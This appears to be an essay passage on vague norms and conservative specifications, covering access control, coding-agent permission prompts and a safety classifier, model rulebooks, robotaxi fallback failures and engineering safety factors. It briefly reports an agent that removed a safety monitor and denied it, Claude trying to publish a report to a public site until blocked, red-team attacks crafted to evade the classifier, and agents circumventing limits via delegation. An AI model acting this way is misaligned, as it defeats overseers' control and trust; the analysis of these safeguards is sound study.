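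A safe harbour often affects people it does not protect. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that harm to third parties is especially likely when intermediaries apply the rule, partly because they dislike risk and find monitoring expensive. For example, a website is safe from copyright claims if it removes everything anyone complains about, but its users lose lawful material when a complaint is mistaken.

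### Fail-safe defaults

Default-deny has been a principle of computer security since Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and defined it as basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A request to an access-control system names a user, an action and an object, such as "Alice wants to read the payroll file". The system grants the request only if a rule permits it, so it refuses any request that no rule covers.

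The argument for this default resembles the earlier one against leaving out a strict sharpening. People are more likely to notice a needless refusal than a wrongful permission. If an administrator forgets to give Alice access, she complains. If the policy instead grants access to everyone it doesn't exclude, a former contractor whom the administrator forgot to exclude could read the payroll file for years.

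Saltzer and Schroeder also call for "complete mediation", which means the system checks every access to every object. Without it, a program could reach the payroll file by an unchecked route, however good the list was.

Allowing a request is sometimes safer than refusing it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. If the lock failed during a fire, the door would still need to open for the people inside. For each kind of request, the designer has to work out whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly refusing it would be worse.

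Access control also benefits from requests that are easy to classify. A system can tell exactly whether Alice asked to read a particular file, so it can apply the policy's rules without interpretation. An AI agent's requests are often harder to classify, because a single line of code can do almost anything.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before doing anything that wasn't on a list of permitted actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the agent's default permissions as "purposefully conservative", since it requested approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could write allow-rules to let certain commands run without a prompt, and administrators could manage settings for everyone in their organization.

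Asking the user to judge each unlisted act is a compromise between default-deny and default-permit, but it means the user can't start a long task and walk away. A sandbox instead isolates the agent's tools so that they can't reach anything important. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability.

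Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans describe work that users care about, while repeated requests to run commands mostly interrupt them.

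Anthropic tested how well people review prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a model that judges whether an action is too risky to go ahead:

| Outcome | Dangerous commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
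| Tester and classifier both blocked it | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the classifier blocked it | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither blocked it | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than programmers who were.

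Users' own lists were also a weak safeguard. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Someone who adds such a rule probably wants to stop approving the same test script every few minutes, but the rule also allows every other program in that language.

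In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. The user's rules still apply first, except for those broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A classifier then reviews the remaining actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Unlisted commands used to require approval, but now they run unless the classifier blocks them. Some acts, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, are "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve, and administrators can add others.

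Anthropic reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). These customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how many tasks an agent completes correctly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between them may explain some of this gap.

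An 89% success rate is no guarantee for a conservative specification. The classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, and these commands were clearly dangerous. But prompts did much worse in the same test, and a strict allowlist gives little protection when users replace it with "allow any Python program".

### Listing only what is clearly forbidden

The rules that govern a language model's overall conduct mostly resemble sure shipwrecks, in that they forbid a few extreme acts and leave the rest to instructions and judgment.

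Anthropic revised its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The Decoder reports that the earlier version was basically a list of principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind the conduct Anthropic wants and keeps rigid rules only for "hard constraints". One of these is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies these constraints only in flagrant cases, where Claude would clearly and knowingly do what they forbid, and leaves less certain cases to Claude's broader judgment.

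Limiting Claude's hard constraints to clear cases makes it reasonable for them to have no exceptions. A ban on knowingly helping to build a weapon of mass destruction doesn't need any, whereas an absolute ban on anything that might help someone build a weapon would block ordinary chemistry lessons, so people would soon demand exceptions. Since the hard constraints are prohibitions, Claude can also obey all of them at once by declining to act.

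OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, has a similar structure. Its highest-ranking rules, the root rules, are "mostly prohibitive", and nobody can override them in a conversation. Within those rules, OpenAI's system messages, developers and users control everything else the model does. This works much like default-permit, except that developers and users can add further limits. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

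OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version organizes the rules around five values and that most of these rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier version and found the red lines unchanged. These include a ban on using the models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as genocide, terrorism and mass surveillance. The examples are clear enough, but "high severity" has borderline cases, so a list of clearly forbidden conduct also has unclear limits.

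The fixed part of the list is now shorter because controlling and communicating side effects has moved from a root principle to a user-level one, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, it makes no functional difference.

Hard constraints leave borderline acts to the model's judgment, whereas under a conservative specification the model refuses them. A general-purpose assistant has little choice but to use judgment, because nobody could list every acceptable answer to every question, and trying to would lead to many needless refusals.

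Judgment is harder to check than a list. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Clear examples are enough for a conservative specification, which disallows the difficult cases, but they are much less helpful to a model that has to decide them.

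A designer can list both permitted and prohibited actions. In auto mode, narrow allow rules permit some actions, like a safe harbour in law, and hard deny rules block others, like a sure shipwreck. A classifier evaluates the rest.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

Suppose an agent is allowed to read its company's files and publish code on the web. Both permissions are reasonable, but an agent that publishes a confidential file it has read causes a leak using only actions on the list.

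A norm such as "protect the company's secrets" concerns whole sequences of steps, so checking a list of permitted steps one at a time misses most of the possibilities. A list of 50 commands allows 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three, counting repeats.

Twenty robots could each pass an elderly resident at a permitted speed, one straight after another, and stop her from crossing the pavement for several minutes. Requiring every sharpening, or precise version, of the norm to agree doesn't prevent this, because it can guarantee that each pass is safe but not that all twenty together are.

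One remedy is to make an agent's permissions depend on what has already happened. After the agent reads a confidential file, it could lose permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. This blocks the leak, but it also blocks harmless messages. A more precise rule would track where the confidential information went, which is difficult when a language model can paraphrase it.

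Another remedy is to describe each step more fully. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a "push", the command that uploads code to a shared repository, is going to a public, private or trusted destination. A push that is routine when the repository is private can be a leak when it is public. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

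Some evidence suggests that such context helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including who could see a repository and whether it contained unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

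Actions by several agents can also combine to cause harm. If one agent may not delete a database but may give tasks to a second agent that can, a list for the first agent alone provides little protection. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Model Spec prohibits models from getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. To enforce this with a list, a designer would have to apply the first agent's restrictions to every agent it instructs.

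### Lists that age

A list can become too narrow when new kinds of conduct appear. Congress wrote the copyright safe harbour in 1998 for services that transmit, store or link to other people's material. A service that generates new images on request doesn't fit those categories easily, but it can still rely on the general legal standard. Under default-deny, a new tool can't be used until someone adds it to the list.

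Courts and officials can keep legal lists up to date. *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2026) examines how judges and bureaucrats have discovered and developed safe harbours under the copyright act and the much older National Labor Relations Act. Davies finds that Congress almost never uses "safe harbor" in a provision's title, although the term appears in the annotations to hundreds of sections of the US Code. Legal lists therefore get much of their content from people who apply the law after it is enacted.

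A list can also become too broad while its wording stays the same. If an agent is allowed to run a particular script, and someone later edits that script to delete old records, the agent is now allowed to delete them. This is more dangerous than an omission because nothing stops working, so the problem is harder to notice. Morse thinks courts should sometimes invalidate a safe harbour because of the harm it does to others, such as when it produces an illegal result that a lawmaker intended. No court reviews an agent's allowlist, so its owner has to.

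Owners mostly add to their lists. The share of Claude Code users with an allow-rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Expiry dates would counteract this, since each permission would lapse after, say, three months unless someone renewed it. But if renewal took one click, people would probably approve it as readily as they approve other prompts. If they had to write a sentence explaining why the agent still needs the permission, renewal would take longer, and some permissions would lapse because nobody could remember what they were for.

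## What to do when no option is clearly permitted

Under the speed limits used so far, the delivery robot can always comply by standing still. This is no longer true when standing still can also break the norm.

Suppose the norm is "don't endanger pedestrians", and the robot meets a man with a walking frame where scaffolding has narrowed the pavement. If the robot passes slowly, it comes within ten centimetres of him. If it waits, he has to step into the road to get round the robot. One admissible sharpening of the norm concerns contact, and it forbids passing that close but allows waiting. Another concerns obstruction, and it forbids blocking his way but allows passing slowly at any distance.

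| Act | Contact sharpening | Obstruction sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | permitted | forbidden |
| Creep past | forbidden | permitted |

"The robot may wait or creep past" is true under both sharpenings, but neither act is clearly permitted. Under default-deny the robot may do neither, but it has to do one or the other, so it is deadlocked.

A conservative specification therefore needs a fallback action, and designers often choose stopping or pulling over. The fallback must itself be clearly acceptable in every situation that might trigger it. Two incidents in San Francisco show how hard that is to guarantee.

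### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the taxi braked hard but still struck the pedestrian. After a collision, Cruise's software would make the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software mistook this collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), and left them critically injured.

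*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the car had already stopped, but set off again a split second later to reach a "minimal risk condition". This is the industry's term for a stable state that keeps the crash risk low when a trip can't continue.

The software got a fact wrong and chose a fallback that suited the facts it had assumed. Vagueness played no part in this, since driving with a person under the car is clearly unsafe. A proof that pulling over is clearly acceptable after a sideways collision would not have helped.

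Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed put. Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average one to ten such collisions per 100 million miles.

### The Waymo standstill

Two years later, staying put was the wrong fallback. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the car then waits for an answer. From about 5 p.m., staff received far more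 requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

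The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe the consequences. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, up from six the previous Saturday, though it accepts it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

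A car that pauses for ten seconds at a dark junction is driving safely on any reasonable reading, but one that blocks an ambulance for half an hour isn't. So stopping can be clearly acceptable at first and clearly unacceptable later. The number of cars that stop at once also matters, because a fallback that is harmless for one car can block a city when hundreds use it.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In effect, people settle the doubtful case once for the whole fleet. This helps with power cuts, but other surprises have caused similar trouble. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis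 get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported traffic jams caused by cars that couldn't navigate flooded streets.

### Stopping, moving aside or asking someone

Stopping is easy to program and to verify, and it avoids the mistakes a machine can make while moving. It is a good fallback where a stationary machine is in nobody's way.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre takes the machine somewhere it can wait without causing trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for the resulting state, citing cars that appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes. The delivery robot might retreat to a doorway. But any such manoeuvre involves moving, and the Cruise car did its worst damage while trying to reach a safer place. A machine that has just hit something should determine what it hit, and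 where that person or thing is now, before it moves again.

Asking a person works well if the machine lacks a fact that the person can see. If the case is borderline, the person can't discover the answer either, but they can make a decision and take responsibility for it. However, many machines may need help at once. Suppose a robotaxi fleet's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes, although demand exceeds capacity by only a quarter. The link between the cars and the staff can also fail. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

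Smith also speculates that staff may have been able to reach the cars but unable to recommend anything the cars would accept. A conservative specification could easily produce this result. If it forbids both waiting and creeping past, a remote worker's "go ahead" changes nothing unless the specification counts it as permission. That permission should cover only borderline acts. Users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt they see, and a tired remote worker might likewise approve a clearly forbidden act.

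### Williams on acting without an answer

If nobody answers in time, the robot needs a further rule for choosing among borderline acts. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams has studied the same problem for people. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who said something to Mary at a party that was a borderline promise to vote for her. They later learn that Fred, her rival, has much better policies. They remember exactly what they said, so there is nothing left to find out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

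1. Advice about what to do has to be something a person can follow. "Do either" meets this condition, but "do neither" doesn't when those are the only options.
2. Anyone who blames the voter for choosing Fred must assume that the words were a promise, and anyone who blames them for choosing Mary must assume that they weren't.
3. A critic who takes no side on that unsettled question therefore has no grounds for blame.
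4. So a person may choose any option that isn't definitely wrong.

In the terms used here, an act is allowed if at least one sharpening permits it. This rule would let the robot wait or creep past. Taken alone, it would also let the robot choose a borderline act when a clearly permitted one was available. Williams addresses this problem with an example. Someone has promised a bird something blue and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. They may give either, but a moral person gives the spoon, because giving the fork could at best keep the promise unreliably.

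The third step is less convincing for a company than for the voter. The robot's operator chooses in advance, when it could still plan a route that avoids the scaffolding, and it profits if the robot creeps past. Critics can object to both facts without taking a side on what "endanger" means. Williams himself says that moral agents avoid such choices where they can.

A robot that makes several choices in a row can also end up doing something that every sharpening forbids. Williams (2014) gives an example in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, will be him. He pays $100 so that Omega will receive thousands, which makes sense if he is Omega. He then cancels the deal for a $50 refund, which makes sense if he isn't. Whether or not he is Omega, the two choices together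 lose him $50 and gain him nothing.

The robot would do something similar if it started to creep past the man and then stopped beside him, because it would be both too close and in his way. If it chose at random at each of the two steps, with equal chances, this would happen in a quarter of encounters. Williams's remedy is to keep a list of sharpenings and, after each act, remove those that forbid it. The next act must be acceptable under at least one that remains, so once the robot starts to pass the man, it finishes.

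In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams treats such a choice as a lasting resolution to decide similar cases the same way. That gives a person some consistency, but in a fleet of robots it would make one robot's arbitrary choice company policy. It is safer to restore the full set of sharpenings after each encounter and report the deadlock to the people who maintain the set.

### Three decision rules and one table

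Williams's test doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. Suppose each sharpening also scores every act and permits only those that score at least 7. The robot can also back up to a wider stretch of pavement, or start passing and stop halfway. Backing up is a minor breach under both sharpenings, because the robot might bump someone behind it and the man has to wait.

| Act | Contact sharpening | Obstruction sharpening | Worst score |
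|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Creep past | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Back up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop halfway | −5 | −5 | −5 |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares rules for choosing when only a range is known for a probability, such as a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. To apply these rules here, let p be the weight on the contact sharpening, anywhere from 0 to 1. Waiting then has an average score of 10p, creeping past has 10(1 − p), and backing up has 4 whatever p is.

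- Maximin selects the act with the best worst-case average. The robot backs up.
- Maximality rejects an act only if some other act has a higher average for every p. The robot may wait, creep past or back up. Waiting beats backing up only when p is above 0.4, and creeping past beats it only when p is below 0.6.
- E-admissibility keeps an act only if it has the highest average for at least one p. The robot may wait or creep past, but not back up, because one of the other two always averages at least 5.

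None of the three rules allows stopping halfway. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three exclude an option if another does better under every probability in the set.

Troffaes gives an argument against maximality that also applies here. Tossing a coin to decide between waiting and creeping past scores an average of 5 under each sharpening, which beats the 4 for backing up. But this comparison assumes that an even chance of 0 or 10 is as good as a certain 5, and rough scores for breaking a norm may not be precise enough to support that.

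The choice between the rules also depends on what p means. If backing up scored 6 under both sharpenings, it would have the highest average whenever p was between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would become E-admissible. Williams discusses a similar rule, Caprice, that allows an act only if it is best on some sharpening. Caprice would still rule out backing up, since some other act is best on each sharpening. To an epistemicist, p is the probability that a hidden boundary lies in a certain place, so backing up is a sensible hedge. If there is no hidden boundary, it's unclear what a p of 0.5 represents.

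Maximin fits a conservative specification best. With 7 as the pass mark, a clearly permitted act scores at least 7 under every sharpening, while any other act scores below 7 under at least one. Maximin therefore always selects a clearly permitted act when there is one. The other rules do not guarantee this. For example, if a clearly permitted act scored 8 under both sharpenings, waiting would still be E-admissible, because its expected score is higher whenever p is above 0.8.

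But maximin needs scores that are comparable across sharpenings, and somebody has to set them. If blocking the man for a moment is only a minor fault, waiting might score 6 instead of 0 under the obstruction sharpening, and the robot should wait. If the robot is blocking a paramedic, waiting should score far below zero. In the original table, maximin selects backing up, although both sharpenings forbid it and Williams's test would rule it out. That seems right for the robot, because a small breach under both sharpenings is better than a serious one under either.

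### When doing nothing breaks the norm

When no option is clearly permitted, an AI assistant usually refuses. Someone who wants a limerick that might offend a few readers loses only a minute to a refusal. But a parent whose child has swallowed a button battery can lose time that matters, especially if they expected an answer and haven't called anyone else.

A prompt, clear refusal at the start often just withholds a benefit and leaves the person where they were. Once the person has relied on the system, a refusal can leave them worse off. A coding agent that declines to move a shop's customer records leaves the shop as it was, but one that stops halfway may leave staff unable to find half their orders. Refusal does the most harm when the person has given up other help or can't get it in time.

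A norm that can be violated by omission can still have a clearly permitted region. Suppose a robot must not move too fast, or so slowly that it obstructs people. Sharpenings of this norm set the minimum speed between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s and the maximum between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, so speeds from 0.4 to 0.5 m/s satisfy all of them. If another reasonable sharpening sets the minimum at 0.6 m/s, no speed satisfies them all. A clearly permitted region exists only if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. When a norm only prohibits acts, inaction stays permitted however many sharpenings are added, but here one more sharpening can remove the last permitted option.

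Designers can look for acts that satisfy both a duty and a prohibition. For example, an assistant that is unsure whether it may give medical advice can tell the parent to call emergency services at once, which helps the child without the assistant attempting a diagnosis.

They can also have the machine act earlier. Ten metres before the scaffolding, the robot could have waited on a wide stretch of pavement and let the man through, which both sharpenings permit. To do this, it has to check, before entering the narrow part, that it can get out without blocking anyone or passing too close.

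## Safety factors and buffer zones

Waiting on the wide stretch of pavement gives the robot room for things to go wrong. Engineers have long expressed such room as a number. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) describes a safety factor as the largest load a structure can bear without failing in a particular way, divided by the load people put on it. The term appears in W.J.M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. A safety margin is an amount to subtract rather than divide by, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.

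### What a safety factor covers

Suppose engineers calculate that a footbridge will collapse under 6 tonnes. With a safety factor of 1.5, the permitted load is 6/1.5 = 4 tonnes. If a crowd exceeds this limit by 20% and the steel is 15% weaker than the engineers assumed, the load is 4.8 tonnes and the real strength is 5.1, so the bridge holds. If the crowd exceeds the limit by 30%, the load is 5.2 tonnes and the bridge falls. In general, it survives a load that is a fraction a too high and a strength that is a fraction b too low if

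1 + a < 1.5(1 − b).

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with statistics. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson points out that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

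Some engineers would prefer to calculate the probability of failure directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single value of the safety factor has no engineering significance by itself, because load and strength both vary. Suppose the footbridge's strength averages 6 tonnes, its heaviest yearly load averages 4, and both follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4 tonnes, the load exceeds the strength about once in 32,000 years. If both standard deviations are twice as large, this happens about once in 44 years, although the ratio of the averages is still 1.5.

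But the reassuring figure depends on the shape of the curve far from the average, where engineers have the least data. Suppose the gap between strength and load follows a logistic curve, which looks much like the normal one but has fatter tails. With the same averages and spreads, once in 44 years becomes once in 39, and once in 32,000 becomes once in 1,400. Hansson notes that test data on materials often aren't enough to distinguish between such curves.

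*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two methods complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain where a number like 1.5 comes from. According to the civil engineer T.V. Galambos, safety factors evolved from the successes and failures of structures and from research on how structures behave. Designers of delivery robots have far less experience to draw on. People may also use up a safety margin once they know about it, as drivers did when they got better brakes and drove faster or braked later.

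All of this concerns facts about loads, materials and people, and a vague norm needs a separate allowance. So far the robot has measured its clearance exactly. If its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, its rule should be

v ≤ min(d − 0.1, 1.0),

where d is now the measured clearance. At a measured half metre, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s. A perfect sensor would restore the lost 0.1 m/s, but speeds just above 0.5 m/s would still be borderline.

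### When a margin gives the same result as unanimity

A margin can also handle vagueness, and sometimes it permits exactly what every sharpening permits. Suppose the robot must wait "out of the way" outside a shop. The usual reading puts its centre inside a rectangle 3 metres by 2, but reasonable people would move that rectangle by up to 0.2 metres in any direction. Call the rectangle P and the largest shift ε. The clearly permitted region follows in four steps:

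1. Each sharpening moves P by some shift t, no longer than ε.
2. The moved rectangle contains a point x exactly when x − t lies in P.
3. So every sharpening permits x exactly when x − t lies in P for every shift t of length ε or less.
4. Together, the points x − t fill the ball of radius ε around x, which on a pavement is a disc.

The clearly permitted region is therefore the set of points whose whole ε-ball lies inside P:

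{x : B(x, ε) ⊆ P}.

For the robot, this is a rectangle 2.6 by 1.6 metres, about 69% of the original area. If the original rectangle were less than 0.4 metres wide, the robot would have nowhere to wait. A second margin would remove another 0.2 metres from each side, much as repeating "definitely" lowered the speed limit.

The derivation works for a region of any shape, but it assumes that every shift up to ε is admissible. If people disagree only about how far the rectangle extends lengthwise, the robot can use the full 2-metre width, so trimming all four sides wastes space. The trimmed rectangle is still conservative, because it lies inside every sharpening.

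### When one margin doesn't fit everywhere

The robot's speed limits differ in shape as well as position, because one family rises with clearance and the other is flat. An author who wanted a simple rule might take the middle of each family as the nominal limit,

v ≤ min(1.5d, 1.25),

and subtract 0.25 m/s everywhere:

| Clearance (m) | Nominal limit (m/s) | Nominal limit minus 0.25 (m/s) | Clearly permitted (m/s) | The margin is |
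|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | too large |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | too small |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | right |

At a clearance of 20 centimetres, the robot travels at only a quarter of the speed that every sharpening allows. At 80 centimetres it may travel at 0.95 m/s, which the strictest clearance rule forbids. A margin of about 0.42 m/s would be large enough at every clearance, but it would limit the robot to 0.83 m/s even on an empty pavement and prevent it from passing anyone at a clearance under 28 centimetres.

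A factor works better than a margin for the clearance family because its members are multiples of one another. Dividing 1.5d by 1.5 gives d, the strictest member, at every clearance. The flat limits differ by constants, so subtracting 0.25 works for them. An author therefore has to know how the sharpenings differ before choosing between a factor and a margin, but an author who knows this can usually write the strictest limits directly. A uniform margin is most useful when the author knows roughly how far apart the reasonable boundaries are but can't describe each one.

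### The hundredfold factor for chemicals

Regulators often have only animal experiments to go on when they decide how much of a food additive people may safely eat. They take the highest dose that had no observed effect and divide it by 100. If rats show no effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

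The usual rationale, as *Current practice and recommendations* (2023) explains it, is that humans may be up to ten times as sensitive as the animals, and that sensitive people may be up to ten times as sensitive as average ones:

acceptable intake = dose with no observed effect / (10 × 10).

Regulators may add further factors if the animal study was short or if even its lowest dose had an effect. Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed dividing by 100 in 1954, and an international expert committee adopted the factor in 1958. The interpretation of 100 as ten times ten came later, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026).

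Critics disagree about whether the factor is too cautious or not cautious enough. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* (2023) observes that a fixed factor is easy to apply and follows the precautionary principle, but, like any uniform margin, may overestimate the uncertainty for one substance and underestimate it for another. The European guidance partly solves this problem by splitting each factor of ten into a part for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and a part for how sensitive the body is to it. Data on a particular chemical can then replace the matching part of the default. If such data reduced the animal-to-human factor from 10 to 2.5, the total would fall from 100 to 25, and the acceptable intake in the example would rise to 120 milligrams a day.

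Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, dispute the common belief that the hundredfold factor describes a worst case and so protects people who are exposed to several chemicals at once. From the history of the factor, they conclude that its originators meant it to cover adequate scenarios, not the worst ones, and that regulators gave up the idea of using it for mixtures decades ago. This matters because limits apply to one chemical at a time. If someone takes in ten chemicals that act on the body in the same way, each at its limit, the combined dose is ten times what a single limit allows, which leaves a factor of 10 instead of 100.

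Others call the factors arbitrary. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) responds with an old maxim against seeking exactness where only an approximation is possible. The maxim is a reason to accept a round number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 100 and not 50. The paper's better answer is that assessors routinely vary the factor by chemical, depending on the quality of the data.

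Most of the hundredfold factor covers ignorance, which research can reduce. But for the allowance for differences between people, somebody also has to decide how much unusual sensitivity a "safe" intake must allow for. More measurements can't settle that, just as they couldn't settle whether the robot's limit must suit the care-home residents.

### Planetary boundaries

Earth scientists use a similar method for the whole planet. The planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes, including climate change and biodiversity loss. As *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* (2021) describes it, each has a safe operating space, a zone of uncertainty where the risk increases, and a high-risk zone. The boundary is at the cautious end of the zone of uncertainty. For carbon dioxide, the 2015 version of the framework put that zone at 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The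 boundary comes before the range where a tipping point might lie because crossing one could do irreversible damage. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) describes the boundaries as buffer zones in front of critical thresholds.

The 2021 paper counted four of the nine boundaries as already crossed. This means humanity has left the clearly safe region for those processes, but it doesn't by itself show that anything has passed a tipping point.

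Some of the numbers rest on convention. For processes that lacked a zone of uncertainty, *Environmental sustainability of European production and consumption assessed against planetary boundaries* (2020) assumes one that ends at twice the boundary. This does little harm, because moving the far end of the zone doesn't change the boundary. The limit on resource use matters more. The paper sets it by halving global consumption, and acknowledges that this is more of a policy target than an estimate of what the planet can bear.

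The strictest boundary concerns "novel entities", such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Persson and colleagues argued that the world had crossed it because companies were releasing these substances faster than anyone could assess them. Richardson and colleagues later set the limit at zero. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2026) accepts that zero is logical under a strict view of precaution. It objects that the other boundaries are based on levels of risk, that societies depend on these substances, and that a limit of zero gives no way to measure how serious a breach is. The last objection is the most damaging, because when every country is over the limit and will stay over it, the limit can't help any of them decide which chemical to phase out first.

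### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI companies face vague boundaries when they decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard that adds protections against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was capable enough to need these protections, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company couldn't rule it out.

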